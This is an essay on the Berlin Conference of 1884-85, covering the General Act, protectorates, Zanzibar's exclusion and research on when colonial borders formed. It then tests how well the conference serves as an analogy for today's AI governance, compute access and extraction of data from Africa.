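# The Berlin Conference of 1884–85 as an analogy for AI governance without Africa

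## What was the Berlin Conference, and what did it decide?

At the Berlin Conference, held from 15 November 1884 to 26 February 1885, fourteen powers agreed rules for trade and territorial claims in Africa, with no African state present. Some commentators in Africa and elsewhere in the Global South now say that governments and companies are making the rules for artificial intelligence, and dividing up its infrastructure, in much the same way. Their comparison covers AI governance summits, which are international meetings where governments, often with companies, agree statements or rules on AI. It also covers compute, the chips and data centres needed to train and run AI models. A compute club is a group of states that share access to advanced chips, or coordinate their supply, and restrict it for others. How closely this resembles Berlin depends on what the diplomats did there, and they spent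 most of their time on customs duties and river traffic.

### The quarrel over the Congo

Unlike the other claimants to the Congo basin, King Leopold II of Belgium acted as a private individual. His International Association of the Congo, which grew out of bodies with scientific and philanthropic aims, employed the explorer Henry Morton Stanley to collect treaties from chiefs along the river. Stanley later said more than 450 chiefs had signed. France also had a treaty, which the naval officer Pierre de Brazza had signed with Makoko, a ruler near Stanley Pool. The French government ratified it in 1882, although Brazza had lacked full powers to conclude it. Portugal relied on much older rights around the river's mouth.

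The French advance worried Britain, which reopened talks with Portugal. On 26 February 1884 the two signed a treaty that would have recognised Portuguese sovereignty over the mouth of the Congo. Whoever held the mouth could close the interior to everyone else's traders, so France and Germany rejected the treaty, Brussels intrigued against it and Manchester merchants complained. The treaty had failed by mid-June, and neither side ever ratified it. In April, the United States had recognised the flag of Leopold's association.

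Craven (2015), in *Between law and history*, traces the conference to exchanges between the German chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, and the French foreign minister, Jules Ferry, from April to October 1884. Both were irritated with Britain. Ferry's government disliked the British position in Egypt, and Bismarck thought London was obstructing German interests in Cameroon, at Angra Pequeña in what is now Namibia, and in the Pacific. They had also seen from the Anglo-Portuguese treaty what could happen if pairs of states settled Central Africa between themselves. The powers also had to decide whether Leopold's association was a sovereign at all, and whether they could trust it to keep the basin open to everybody's trade. Norman Dwight Harris, in *Europe and Africa*, adds prestige as a motive, since Germany had played almost no part in colonial affairs and Bismarck wanted it to play a prominent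 one.

France and Germany sent joint invitations on 8 October. The agenda had three items: free commerce in the basin and mouths of the Congo, free navigation on the Congo and the Niger, and the formalities that would make a new occupation on the African coast count as effective.

By then the Scramble for Africa, the rapid European conquest and partition of the continent between about 1880 and 1914, was already under way. Craven argues that the prospect of a conference sped it up, since each power wanted to arrive in as strong a position as possible. Germany proclaimed protectorates over Togoland and Cameroon within ten days of each other in July 1884. While the delegates met, the explorer Joseph Thomson was making treaties in Sokoto and Gandu for a British trading company, and Carl Peters was doing the same in East Africa for the Society for German Colonisation.

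### Who had a seat

The fourteen participants were Germany, France, Britain, Portugal, Belgium, Spain, Italy, the Netherlands, Denmark, Sweden-Norway, Austria-Hungary, Russia, the Ottoman Empire and the United States. The United States reserved the right to reject the outcome and never ratified it. The Ottoman Empire was not initially invited. According to *Berlin West Africa Conference and the Ottoman Empire's Attitude at the Conference*, the Sultan's government lobbied to attend, and Germany invited it after finding no obstacle to its participation. Ottoman diplomats then worked on borders, the religious rights of Muslims and the empire's own areas of sovereignty.

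Countries could take part without having a stake in Africa. Seven of the fourteen participants (France, Britain, Germany, Portugal, Belgium, Italy and Spain) later became occupying powers there. Six others (Austria-Hungary, Russia, Denmark, the Netherlands, Sweden-Norway and the United States) gained no African territory. The fourteenth, the Ottoman Empire, already held Libya and a nominal claim to Egypt.

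Leopold did not attend, though EBSCO's *Berlin Conference and the Partition of Africa* identifies him as the main beneficiary. His ally Stanley sat with the American delegation as a technical adviser. Leopold did much of his business outside the formal sessions, through separate conventions in which governments recognised his association. Germany signed a week before the opening, Britain in December, and France and Portugal in February. The French and Portuguese conventions also set frontiers. By the time the delegates signed the final treaty, the association had enough recognition to join it, and within months it became the Congo Free State, later notorious for its brutality.

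### The General Act

The conference's final treaty, the *General Act of the Berlin Conference on West Africa, 26 February 1885*, has 38 articles. Only two deal with how a power acquires land, and most of the others concern commerce and shipping. The treaty came into force on 19 April 1886, according to the UK Parliament's *General Act of the Conference at Berlin*.

Article 1 opened the Congo basin to the trade of all nations. The delegates extended the area well beyond the river's catchment, adding a strip of Atlantic coast and a zone running east to the Indian Ocean, from five degrees north down to the mouth of the Zambezi. Under Articles 3 to 5, a power ruling anywhere in this area could not charge import or transit duties or grant monopolies. It could tax imported goods only to recover what it had spent on helping trade. Foreigners could buy and sell property there, and practise their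 professions on the same terms as the ruling power's nationals. The signatories could reconsider duty-free imports after twenty years.

The signatories acknowledged that in the eastern zone they were binding only themselves, and that free trade would apply in the territory of an independent sovereign state only if that state approved. They promised to use their "good offices" with the governments on the Indian Ocean shore to obtain this approval. Portugal held part of that shore, and the Sultan of Zanzibar claimed much of the rest.

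The delegates used almost identical wording for the Congo (Article 13) and the Niger (Article 26). Merchant ships of every nation could navigate both rivers on equal terms, paying for services such as pilots and harbours but never for passage itself. For the Congo, the powers planned but never set up an international commission in which each signatory could have one delegate. It would have written the river rules, fixed pilot charges, raised loans and, if necessary, called in warships. On the Niger, by contrast, Britain and France each undertook to apply the rules on their own stretches, so no commission oversaw Britain there.

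The humanitarian promises are in Articles 6 and 9. In Article 6, powers with authority or influence in the free-trade area bound themselves to "watch over the preservation of the native tribes", to improve their moral and material condition and to help suppress slavery. They also guaranteed freedom of worship and gave special protection to missionaries, scientists and explorers. In Article 9, they declared that the Congo basin could not serve as a market or a route for the slave trade, and each promised to use every means it had to end that trade. The arrangements for enforcing these promises were very weak. The river commission was to supervise the welfare pledges, but only in places where no power ruled. The signatories created a procedure for anyone wronged by the commission's own agents, but it began with a complaint to the consul of the victim's country, and most people living on the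 Congo had no consul.

Two articles dealt with land. Article 34 required any power that took new territory on the African coast, or assumed a protectorate there, to notify the other signatories so that they could make their own claims. It did not require the power to notify the inhabitants. In Article 35 the signatories accepted a duty to establish enough authority in the coastal regions they occupied to protect existing rights and, where it applied, freedom of trade and transit. Under this principle, known as effective occupation, a power had to exercise real authority over African coastal land for the others to recognise its claim. The word "effective" appears in the chapter's heading but not in Article 35 itself.

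Later descriptions tend to overstate the principle. The German Federal Foreign Office's *General Act of the Berlin West Africa Conference, 26 February 1885* describes a requirement for structures of authority throughout a claimed territory, which ended claims by flag-raising alone. The wording of the Act itself supports less than that. The duty applied only to coasts, and the signatories set no deadline for meeting it and appointed no judge to decide whether a power had done so. The notification rule exempted territory that a power already possessed, so Germany did not have to give notice of its claims from the previous July.

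### Did protectorates count?

Article 34 required powers to give notice of both possessions and protectorates, but Article 35 required them to establish authority only in regions they "occupied". A protectorate, in the older sense, left the local ruler in place and gave the protecting state charge of foreign relations. Germany and France wanted the duty to establish authority to cover protectorates as well, but Britain successfully opposed this.

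Britain cared whether Article 35 covered protectorates because of the treaties it had been signing. Consul Hewett had been collecting signatures in the Niger delta on a model treaty, which Craven describes. The ruler received the Queen's favour and protection. In return, he promised not to deal with other foreign powers and accepted British consular jurisdiction over British subjects and foreigners under British protection. The treaty did not mention sovereignty. In October 1884, Percy Anderson of the Foreign Office was still asking his colleagues how they proposed to interpret these treaties, since the Germans read their own, similar ones as creating an exclusive protectorate. Had Article 35 covered protectorates, Britain would have needed officials and courts in places where it had little more than a consul. Its ministers also feared how the precedent might affect the rest of the empire.

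In January 1885, the British foreign secretary, Lord Granville, gave his delegate an argument for Britain's position that sounded respectful of Africans. He argued that annexation meant taking sovereignty, while a protectorate recognised "the right of the aborigines, or other actual inhabitants, to their own country", and the protecting power took only what it needed to keep its paramount authority.

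In practice the distinction worked against the people it described. Craven, following the historian Jörg Fisch, argues that the conference produced a new legal form, the "colonial protectorate". It let a European power treat territory as if the local ruler had ceded it, and Article 35 did not impose even the modest duties that came with occupation. The two routes to a colony also rested on contradictory premises, since occupation assumed that the land had no sovereign, while a treaty of protection required one who was competent to sign it.

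On 31 January 1885 the American delegate John Kasson told the conference that a valid occupation should require the "voluntary consent of the natives whose country is taken possession of", unless they had provoked the aggression. He argued that international law was moving towards recognising the right of native tribes to dispose of themselves and their land. The delegates wrote no such condition into the treaty. Anxious British officials had consulted Sir Edward Hertslet on the question the previous December, and he had replied that consent did not seem necessary on all occasions.

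Leopold's defenders later found the consent argument very useful, so it was not simply the humane side of the debate. If the chiefs had freely given his association their sovereignty, the association owed nothing to the powers at Berlin, and the powers could not change its obligations. Historians still disagree about whether the chiefs understood Stanley's treaties as giving up sovereignty.

### The Sultan of Zanzibar

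The German Federal Foreign Office now concedes that nobody consulted an African representative at any point. Fisch, whom Craven cites, points out that all the important European governments acknowledged Zanzibar's full sovereignty at the time but still did not invite it. The organisers therefore could not have claimed that Africa had no recognisable states.

Sultan Barghash bin Said asked to send a representative anyway, but Britain stopped him. It did so "derisorily" according to African Arguments (2024), which gives no source for this, and Patrick Gathara writes in an essay reposted by The News Nigeria (2019) that the British laughed the request off. A rival explanation is that British anti-slavery campaigners pressed their government to keep out a state involved in the slave trade. They may have done so, but slavery does not seem to have been the test for admission, since it was still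 legal in the Ottoman Empire, which had asked for a seat and got one. The refusal does not seem to be in doubt, but it would take the British correspondence to establish the motive.

Barghash soon had reason to regret his absence. Peters and his companion Jühlke had been making treaties in Usagara, Nguru, Useguha and Ukami, on the East African mainland. In April 1885 the Sultan protested to Germany that these districts belonged to him, and on 11 May he protested to Britain as well. According to Harris's *Europe and Africa*, Bismarck replied that Germany was violating no valid right of Zanzibar and was only setting up trading posts, as the Berlin agreement entitled any European power to do.

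That entitlement is hard to find in the text. Articles 34 and 35 concern coasts, but these districts lay inland. In Article 1, the signatories had conceded that they could not impose even free trade on an independent state without its approval. Barghash had been unable to make either point in Berlin.

Article 37 of the General Act let states that had not signed it join later, on terms that others had already fixed. Sultan Barghash of Zanzibar joined on 8 November 1886, with a reservation about free trade. Five months earlier, delegates of Britain, France and Germany had signed a joint opinion on how far his possessions extended. Potsdam University of Applied Sciences' *West African Conference (Berlin Congo Conference 1884/85)* lists a German file on accessions to the Act that also covers Liberia, an independent republic that, like Zanzibar, had no seat at the conference.

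### What the Lagos papers wrote

The best-known African comment on the conference comes from the Lagos Observer, a newspaper in the British colony of Lagos. A week before the signing, it wrote that perhaps nobody had ever seen "a robbery on so large a scale". Modern writers mostly quote the line secondhand. African Arguments takes it from the Nigerian historian Godfrey Uzoigwe, and The Guardian Nigeria's *140 years after the Berlin West Africa Conference* also cites him. At least one African editor had therefore reached this verdict before the treaty existed, and well before its results could be seen.

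Gathara concludes that few people in Africa or the diaspora were fooled. That is probably true of the Lagos press, but it represented a small group with interests of its own. Omu (1978), in *Press and Politics in Nigeria, 1880-1937*, estimates that an individual paper sold about 200 copies in the early 1880s and had an audience nearer 4,000, counting people who heard it read aloud. The journalists were mostly Saros, freed slaves and their descendants who had come to Lagos from Sierra Leone, and nearly all of them were also traders. A long war in the Yoruba country inland was ruining their business.

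Lagos newspapers that attacked European conquest elsewhere asked for British intervention next door. In 1882 the Observer complained of the colonial government's "deplorable high tension of indifference" to the fighting. In 1884, the year the conference opened, it assured the government that the paper's "brethren on the mainland" would readily welcome a foreign power. Omu thinks the editors naively saw Britain as a disinterested arbitrator and realized their mistake only later. Six years after the conference, according to Gathara, another Lagos editor compared its legacy with the slave trade, writing that Europeans had once seized African people and now there was "a forcible possession of our land".

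## How much did the conference change for Africa?

The Berlin Conference drew few of Africa's borders, although many people learn at school that Europeans carved up the continent there. Noema's *The Surprising Durability Of Africa's Colonial Borders*, for example, describes borders "hastily drawn without any African involvement" at the conference. Specialists gave up the school version long ago. Even Patrick Gathara, who thinks the conference did Africa lasting harm, calls it apocryphal in a 2025 essay for African Arguments. Scholars still disagree about whether the conference changed much for the people living in Africa.

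### When the borders appeared

*Endogenous Colonial Borders* (Paine, Qiu and Ricart-Huguet, 2024, American Political Science Review) covers all 107 borders between pairs of territories on the colonial map of about 1960. It records when each border first appeared and when it last had a major revision. A revision counted as major if a province or district changed hands, if the powers added a new stretch of border, or if they swapped one kind of feature for another, such as a straight line for a river.

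By 1887, two years after the conference, 31% of African borders existed in some form and only 7% were final. The median border first appeared in 1891 and took its final shape in 1908. Europeans claimed 22% of the African interior in 1887, 58% in 1895 and 90% in 1902. The conference helped outline one colony, Leopold's Congo, but the powers later replaced straight lines in the north and west with rivers, and moved the eastern border to match the limits of the Rwandan and Burundian kingdoms.

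The dates rule out the idea that the delegates divided Africa at the conference, but they are weaker evidence on whether the conference sped up the division that followed. British agents signed an average of 0.9 treaties a year with African rulers between 1808 and 1883, and 59 a year between 1884 and 1893. The increase coincides with the conference, but the race for territory had begun before the delegates met, so the treaty counts cannot show how much of the increase was due to the conference.

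### How African rulers moved the lines

Those treaties gave some African rulers influence over where the borders ran. The General Act's rules on occupation were too vague to settle rival claims, so the powers fell back on the principle of suzerainty, under which whoever held a recognised treaty with a ruler gained all the land under that ruler. A European government and the ruler it had signed with therefore both wanted the ruler's realm to be as large as possible, while the rival government wanted it smaller. Both governments needed evidence, and much of it had to come from African rulers and translators.

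For example, a British company obtained a treaty in 1885 with the caliph of Sokoto, in what is now northern Nigeria. In 1890, France accepted that Britain should have everything that "fairly belongs to the Kingdom of Sokoto". Neither government knew where the kingdom ended, so they drew a straight line from the Niger to Lake Chad. France later gathered evidence that Maradi and Zinder, to the north, were independent of Sokoto. The two governments first revised the line in 1898, and a treaty of 1904 assigned the peoples of both places to France as far as possible.

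African rulers could sometimes get a border changed. In 1922, a plan to divide German East Africa between Britain and Belgium cut the region of Gisaka off from Rwanda. The Rwandan king, Musinga, and his Belgian and Catholic allies campaigned against the loss, and the two governments moved the border to the Kagera River. Menelik II of Ethiopia gained far more by winning a war. European governments ignored the territorial claims he made in 1891, but negotiated borders directly with him after he defeated Italy in 1896.

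Paine and colleagues find that historical political frontiers directly shaped 66 of the 107 borders (62%). They counted a border only if they had evidence that Europeans knew where such a frontier lay and deliberately placed the border there. African rulers influenced fewer borders than this total, because precolonial African states affected only 47 of the 107 (44%). The rest of the 66 reflect such things as white settlement in southern Africa, Ottoman territory and nomads' grazing land.

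The coding involves judgement, as the researchers acknowledge, but a statistical test that does not depend on it supports the same conclusion. They divided the continent into 10,341 squares about 55 kilometres across and mapped 46 precolonial states onto them. After allowing for geography and other factors, the presence of a precolonial state's frontier in a square raised the chance that the square contained a colonial border from 14.2% to 23.8%. Squares wholly inside a state had a 6.6% chance, against 16% for the rest.

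Treaties with African rulers did not amount to consent, because they could affect where the border between colonies ran but rarely whether there would be a colony. People without a centralised state had even less to bargain with. The European powers discussed moving a border that split the Ewe, in what are now Ghana and Togo, but decided against it because the Ewe had no clear political frontier. Paine and colleagues argue that complaints about badly drawn borders leave out a second harm, which political scientists call suffocation. Europeans forced many peoples with no shared political history into a few large colonies, and more careful borders would not have prevented that.

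### Did a failed treaty still matter?

In 1996, the historian Simon Katzenellenbogen wrote of Africa's borders, "It didn't happen at Berlin." *African Borders*, a shorter account of findings by Paine, Qiu and Ricart-Huguet, also quotes his view that the conference "did not really accomplish much" apart from creating the Congo Free State.

Sybil Crowe reached a similar verdict in 1942, in what is still the leading history of the conference. In a passage Craven quotes, she reviews the treaty's aims and finds that nearly all of them failed. Monopolies replaced free trade on both rivers. The centre of Africa became Belgian instead of international, and Germany violated the Congo's neutrality in 1914. The rules on occupation amounted to "little more than a simple promise to notify", and they covered a West African coast that the powers had already almost entirely seized. Crowe seems to overstate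 this last point. The Act covered the coasts of the whole continent, and Europeans claimed only 56% of the land within 300 kilometres of the sea in 1887, by Paine and colleagues' measure.

Other historians give the conference more weight. William Roger Louis, in a 1971 volume co-edited with Prosser Gifford, conceded that the Act had some influence on the course of partition. Craven also cites Louis on its role in shaping later designs for League of Nations mandates, under which the victors of the First World War governed Germany's former colonies. Godfrey Uzoigwe, whom Gathara cites, argues that the powers extended the coastal rules inland by combining them with older doctrines about spheres of influence. The encyclopedia entry *Berlin Conference* attributes the partition to the bilateral bargains made alongside the Act. That is right for the Congo, but the treaties that divided most of the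 interior came later, between 1889 and 1894.

The legal historian Antony Anghie, whom Craven sets against Crowe, argues instead that Berlin "transformed Africa into a conceptual terra nullius", meaning land that belongs to nobody. Europeans knew that Africa had rulers, but Anghie argues that they treated those rulers' claims to sovereignty as inferior to their own, and so could discuss African polities as things to be disposed of by law.

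In the following years, European jurists argued over what the treaty implied. Édouard Engelhardt and Ernest Nys held that a power needed the consent of the local authorities. John Westlake replied in 1894 that "uncivilised tribes" had no sovereignty to give, so a treaty with them could not by itself create a title to land. The 2024 African Arguments essay traces the view of Africans as people without agency from Berlin into later doctrine, court rulings and treaties.

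Much of this disagreement is between people answering different questions. Crowe asked whether the treaty achieved its aims, and Paine and colleagues asked where the borders came from. Anghie asks what standing African polities had in European law afterwards, which a conference could damage without drawing any borders. But Crowe and Anghie directly disagree about the conference's importance for international law, which Crowe thought very small.

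Scholars also disagree about whether Europeans regarded African rulers as sovereign. Paine and colleagues, following the legal historian Charles Alexandrowicz, maintain that European governments accepted these rulers as legally sovereign and therefore needed treaties with them. If so, Europeans did not see Africa as a terra nullius. Paine and colleagues have the better evidence about diplomatic practice, since governments did argue over these treaties and move borders because of them. Anghie's description fits Westlake's theory much better. It also partly fits the treaties, which treated rulers as sovereign enough to sign but typically had them give up control of their foreign relations. Craven, writing about the Congo, calls this "a sovereignty intelligible only at the moment in which it was negated".

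### The Congo Free State

Craven tries to reconcile the two camps by arguing that the Act had large effects even though its rules failed. His main example is the Congo. Leopold's association, which had gained recognition during the conference, became the Congo Free State on 19 July 1885 and claimed most of the free-trade basin. Opening the interior to trade meant paying for police, courts and a railway around the rapids. The Act banned import duties, the obvious source of money, and a general tax would have raised little in a country with few Europeans and no cash economy. The state survived largely on a lottery and on Belgian loans of 25 million francs in 1890 and seven million in 1895.

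In September 1891 the Congo Free State took ownership of all "vacant" land and of the ivory and rubber on it. Traders who bought either from Africans could be charged with possessing stolen goods. This gave the state a monopoly over most of the Congo basin, although the Berlin treaty had banned monopolies there. In place of a tax, the administration demanded weekly labour from the inhabitants as porters, paddlers and rubber gatherers, and its agents enforced this with notorious brutality.

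Craven thinks Leopold's greed alone cannot explain this outcome. That seems fair, but the tariff ban does not fully explain it either. Britain and Germany had accepted the same limits in their own parts of the free-trade zone, but they could draw on their national treasuries, whereas Leopold needed his colony to make money. By the time he seized the land, the powers had also agreed to let him charge import duties. The Act gave him a motive to extract wealth from the Congo, but it did not require him to use force.

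The humanitarian pledges did little to restrain Leopold, since no institution existed to enforce them. They were more useful to his critics. The British Foreign Office compiled a 265-page brief accusing him of violating the "spirit of the Berlin Act". Campaigners, a report by the British consul Roger Casement and a commission of inquiry in 1904–05 added to the pressure, and Belgium took over the colony in 1908. In 1919, a new treaty replaced almost all of the Berlin Act.

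### Zanzibar's seat at Brussels

The promise to end the slave trade led to another conference, held in Brussels from 18 November 1889 to 2 July 1890. Leopold, the host, also used it to get permission for import duties of up to 10% in the Congo basin. Zanzibar, which Britain had kept out of the Berlin Conference, took part in this one. The London Gazette's 1892 printing of the resulting treaty lists the Sultan among the treaty's seventeen parties.

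The Sultan's plenipotentiaries, the delegates with power to sign for him, were Sir John Kirk and Guillaume Göhring. Kirk was also a plenipotentiary for Britain and Göhring was one for Germany, and the London Gazette shows each man's name twice among the signatures. Kirk had been Britain's consul-general in Zanzibar until 1887, and Africa and the New Imperialism's *KIRK, Sir John* also lists him as a director of the Imperial British East Africa Company. The Sultan had sent a delegate of his own, who had reached London by late October 1889, according to a brief report in the Ashburton Guardian, *An Anti-Slavery Delegate*. That delegate is not among the Sultan's signatories, and it is unclear what part, if any, he played at Brussels.

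An exchange in the House of Commons suggests how British politicians understood the arrangement. According to Hansard, in February 1890 the MP Sydney Buxton asked about the recruitment of slaves in Zanzibar to work in the Congo Free State. He wanted to know whether London had instructed Britain's plenipotentiaries, one of whom he understood to represent the Sultan as well, to protest. Buxton evidently thought the British government was the right body to ask, though his question does not prove that Kirk took his orders on Zanzibar from it.

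The treaty that Kirk and Göhring signed for the Sultan promoted European expansion. In Article I, as printed in The London Gazette, the powers declared that the best ways to fight the slave trade in the interior included colonial administration, "strongly occupied stations", railways, telegraph lines and limits on imports of modern firearms.

Britain and Germany were settling Zanzibar's future outside the conference. On 14 June 1890, while it was still in session, Britain and the Sultan signed the *Agreement between the Sultan of Zanzibar and Colonel Euan-Smith*, which placed the Sultan's dominions under British protection. Nine days later, according to Hansard, an MP asked whether Britain had obtained French consent to abandon an 1862 declaration in which both countries promised to respect Zanzibar's independence.

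On 1 July, the day before the Brussels signing, Britain and Germany concluded the treaty reproduced in German History in Documents and Images' *Anglo-German Treaty*. Britain promised to use its full influence to make the Sultan cede the island of Mafia and part of his mainland to Germany in return for compensation. Germany agreed to recognise a British protectorate over the rest.

Sultan Ali, who had come to the throne that February, played some part in these events. *East Africa and the Legal Abolition of Slavery* argues that he helped shape an anti-slavery decree he issued that year, in talks with the British consul-general, Charles Euan-Smith. Euan-Smith also reported that Ali welcomed the protectorate "with the most evident satisfaction", but he was not a neutral witness, because he had earlier tried to depose the previous Sultan in Ali's favour. Ali bargained in his own capital rather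 than at Brussels, and only within narrow limits. He proposed cutting the 30% tax on cloves so that plantation owners could afford free workers, but the British prime minister, Lord Salisbury, had the clause removed.

Zanzibar had a seat at Brussels, but the men who signed for it also represented the two governments that were dividing its territory. Brussels therefore suggests that formal participation offered little protection when those governments had agreed on something else, but it is a poor test of what an independent African delegation might have achieved.

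Britain proclaimed the protectorate over Zanzibar in November 1890. On the 18th, its minister in Washington sent the American government a copy of the notice and said that Britain had also informed the other parties to the Berlin Act (*Sir Julian Pauncefote to Mr. Blaine*). Zanzibar itself had been a party to the Act since 1886.

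## Who compares AI governance to the Berlin Conference, and what do they mean?

Few people have compared AI governance to the Berlin Conference by name. Those who do usually have in mind the version of the conference taught in schools, and they use it to make several complaints, any of which could be true without the others. One is exclusion, the claim that other people are making the rules for AI without Africans. Another is division, the claim that outsiders are dividing Africa's markets and infrastructure among themselves. The most common is extraction, the claim that foreigners take data, culture or minerals out of Africa and keep most of the value.

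### The writers who name Berlin

The most developed comparison comes from an unsigned article by Kenya's Nation Media Group, which the business news site Zawya carried in May 2026. The Africa Forward Summit in Nairobi, a meeting of heads of state, technology executives and investors, prompted the article. The writer recalls that outside powers settled the first scramble for Africa "in a Berlin conference room in 1884" without consulting an African government. The writer argues that a new scramble is under way through data infrastructure, computing power, the governance of online platforms and the laws that determine who controls data.

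The writer objects to the terms of foreign investment rather than to Africa's absence, since the summit met in an African capital and African leaders attended. In the first industrial era, foreign capital built railways that carried minerals away, and the value accumulated elsewhere. Data centres could repeat this pattern if investors set the conditions. The writer therefore wants African governments to demand local training, technology transfer, storage of data in Africa and revenue that stays there. They would bargain jointly through the digital trade protocol of the African Continental Free Trade Area (AfCFTA). The model is the European Union, whose data rules became a global standard because foreign companies wanted access to its market.

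The article offers much less support for the division claim. The writer lists Gulf investors, France and China as contenders. The United Arab Emirates invested more than $100 billion in Africa between 2020 and 2024, and Chinese digital infrastructure now reaches nearly every country on the continent. But the writer describes no agreement among these rivals about who gets what, so "scramble" fits better than "Berlin".

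A month later, Mpedi and Ikalafeng (2026), in *Africa lacks AI laws to protect culture and intellectual property*, warned that Africans "cannot afford a 21st-century digital Berlin Conference". Letlhokwa Mpedi is vice-chancellor of the University of Johannesburg and Thebe Ikalafeng is chancellor of Sol Plaatje University, both in South Africa. Their article first appeared in the newspaper Business Day on 12 June 2026.

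They give Berlin two sentences in an article mostly about culture. They write that the conference "made decisions about Africa without Africa at the table". This is a claim about exclusion, but they name no AI meeting that does the same. Nearly everything else in the article is about extraction. They argue that AI companies absorb African music, stories and designs without permission or payment. For instance, they say image generators have reproduced the Xhosa-inspired knitwear of the South African designer Laduma Ngxokolo without credit or compensation. They also write that every major training dataset contains African music. They offer no evidence for this, though it would be surprising if the largest datasets contained no African music.

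After a long legal fight, South Africa secured a geographical indication for rooibos tea, which reserves the name for the product of a particular place. Mpedi and Ikalafeng want similar protection for culture that AI developers use, along with a joint AfCFTA position on training data. African governments could adopt much of this without being included in anyone else's summit. Mpedi and Ikalafeng think Africa still has "a genuine window to write rules", so they hope to prevent a digital Berlin rather than claiming it has already happened.

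Tumwekwasize Bahene Francis of the Uganda Management Institute made the comparison in an abstract for a colloquium in Bordeaux on 20–22 May 2026. The abstract appears in IATNPRI's *Penser le rapport à l’IA et les technologies numériques* (2026). Tumwekwasize calls technology giants "the new imperialists" and accuses them of using free internet schemes, gaps in privacy protection and targeted advertising to make money from African users' data. Tumwekwasize then asks how this differs from a conference that partitioned Africa "without African voices at the table". One difference is that fourteen governments negotiated a treaty in Berlin, while the companies Tumwekwasize criticises are competing for customers.

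### The AI summits and the compute clubs

None of these writers compares the Berlin Conference to the AI governance summits in Bletchley Park, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, to the G7, or to a compute club. If anyone has done so in print, the comparison does not seem to have caught on.

Critics of the summits tend to complain of exclusion without mentioning Berlin, so such complaints aren't evidence that the analogy is widespread. Modern Diplomacy's *The AI Revolution Is Reshaping the World* (2026) describes Africa's presence at the summits as inconsistent, with a few English-speaking states often representing the continent. In *India AI Impact Summit*, Nalwoga (2026) found "a stark representation gap" in New Delhi, even though Africans had taken part in the preparatory working groups.

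In *AI rules are being written now*, Zaaiman argues that several centres are developing rules at once, that no bloc controls the process, and that Africa is already engaged but poorly coordinated. If that is right, no single meeting could settle AI governance the way people imagine the Berlin Conference settled the division of Africa. Having several centres would not help Africa much, though, if its governments had little influence in any of them.

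*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) comes closest to a Berlin argument about compute. It attributes Africa's dependence on foreign AI to "computational poverty" and calls the result a new form of digital colonialism. The barrier it describes is cost. Chips can be too expensive for African developers without any agreement among states to exclude them, so the paper is not yet objecting to such an agreement.

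People also often compare meetings about Africa held in Europe to the Berlin Conference. The Zambian art historian Andrew Mulenga did so with an academic conference in Cologne, in the Mast's *Does the “African Futures” conference suggest a new scramble for Africa?* (2023). More than 2,000 scholars attended, and Mulenga was one of the speakers. He objected that Africa's future was again being discussed in Germany, and that German officials had at first refused him a visa although he had an invitation and German funding. The visa complaint could apply to many AI meetings. But if people make the Berlin comparison this readily, its use is little evidence that an event closely resembles the Berlin Conference.

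### Scrambles, land laws and quarries

More writers invoke the Scramble for Africa than the Berlin Conference. The phrase "new scramble" predates the current argument about AI. Megatrends Afrika (2025) cites a 2019 leader in The Economist with that title.

In *Scramble for Africa 2.0*, the South African technology analyst Diphoko (2026) recalls European powers carving up the continent "with rulers and pencils" but does not mention Berlin. Diphoko sees a race for data and cites separate national deals as evidence, including Google's cloud region in Johannesburg, a three-year agreement to bring the AI model Claude into Rwandan public services, and a deal with the company Atlas Park to map the geology of the Democratic Republic of the Congo using AI. Diphoko worries that whoever controls those maps could dictate the terms of mineral exploration for decades. The deals may well create dependence,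 but they are not a partition among outsiders. Diphoko also does not claim that Africa is excluded, and concludes that it has "the power to define the rules of the race".

Mbali Hlophe, a member of South Africa's Gauteng provincial legislature, draws on a different historical example in an article for Daily Maverick. She had heard the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio tell a conference in Paris that anyone not at the table is on the menu. She replies that Africa was on the menu in 1913, when the Natives Land Act forced Black South Africans off their land and into migrant labour in the mines. She sees the same pattern in the Congolese miners, some of them children, who dig cobalt by hand for a supply chain that ends in data centres.

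The Land Act suits an argument about labour better than the Berlin Conference does. Hlophe fears that AI could sharply reduce the value of human work in a country with unemployment above 30%, and the Act changed how people could earn a living. South Africa's own parliament passed it, so it is an awkward model for a whole continent. But it is useful for thinking about what national governments do, and Hlophe's first demand is that the South African presidency take charge of AI policy.

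She also thinks African governments have more leverage than they realise. They could make access to cobalt, platinum, lithium and graphite conditional on safety standards, technology transfer and investment in African research. She probably overstates how much AI depends on these minerals when she writes that its supply chain would collapse without them, since cobalt, for example, goes mostly into batteries. Still, a government can withhold ore much more easily than data that companies have already copied.

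Others complain about extraction without drawing the historical parallel. A contributor to the Mail & Guardian wants Africa to stop being the world's "digital quarry". Tredger (2026) reports in *Africa urged to cement digital sovereignty* that South Africa's deputy communications minister, Mondli Gungubele, told a Cape Town audience in November 2026 that much of the value of African users' data still leaves the continent. In the same speech, he welcomed tens of billions of rand in planned data-centre investment, some of it from global cloud companies.

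The writers who offer a historical parallel agree on extraction and little else:

| Writer | Parallel | Exclusion | Division | Extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nation Media Group, on Zawya | Berlin Conference | No, the objection is to the terms | Rivals compete, with no agreement | Data and revenue |
| Mpedi and Ikalafeng | Berlin Conference | Yes, as a warning | No | Culture and data |
| Tumwekwasize, in IATNPRI | Berlin Conference | Yes | In the title only | User data |
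| Diphoko | Scramble for Africa | No | A race among companies | Data |
| Hlophe, in Daily Maverick | Natives Land Act | Yes | No | Minerals |

The claim most people associate with Berlin, that outside powers are dividing up Africa, has the least evidence. The Social Science Research Council describes competition instead. Chinese companies and state investors are paying for data centres and energy, while Western partners fund schemes that aim to expand African-owned computing capacity.

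### Is it colonialism?

Many people make a broader charge of digital colonialism, meaning that foreign control of a country's digital technology continues colonial rule in a new form. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) cites a 2021 essay on "US empire" by Michael Kwet, who used the term in his title. Others apply it beyond the United States. An essay for Chatham House, written after EU governments approved the AI Act in May 2024, counts American and Chinese systems as potentially colonial because both carry foreign values. It also criticises European regulation as paternalism. Nobody would force African states to adopt the EU's rules, but they might comply to keep access to European markets. The Nation writer wants African states to copy this use of market power.

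In *Beyond Digital Colonialism*, an abstract for an academic roundtable, Ajibona argues that the term "digital colonialism" has become too imprecise to be useful. Ajibona distinguishes it from data colonialism, an idea associated with Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias, and criticizes only digital colonialism. In Couldry and Mejias's theory, turning people's lives into data is itself a colonial act, whether those people live in Ohio or Lagos. Digital colonialism is a claim about countries, that Western technological dominance of the Global South carries on from territorial rule.

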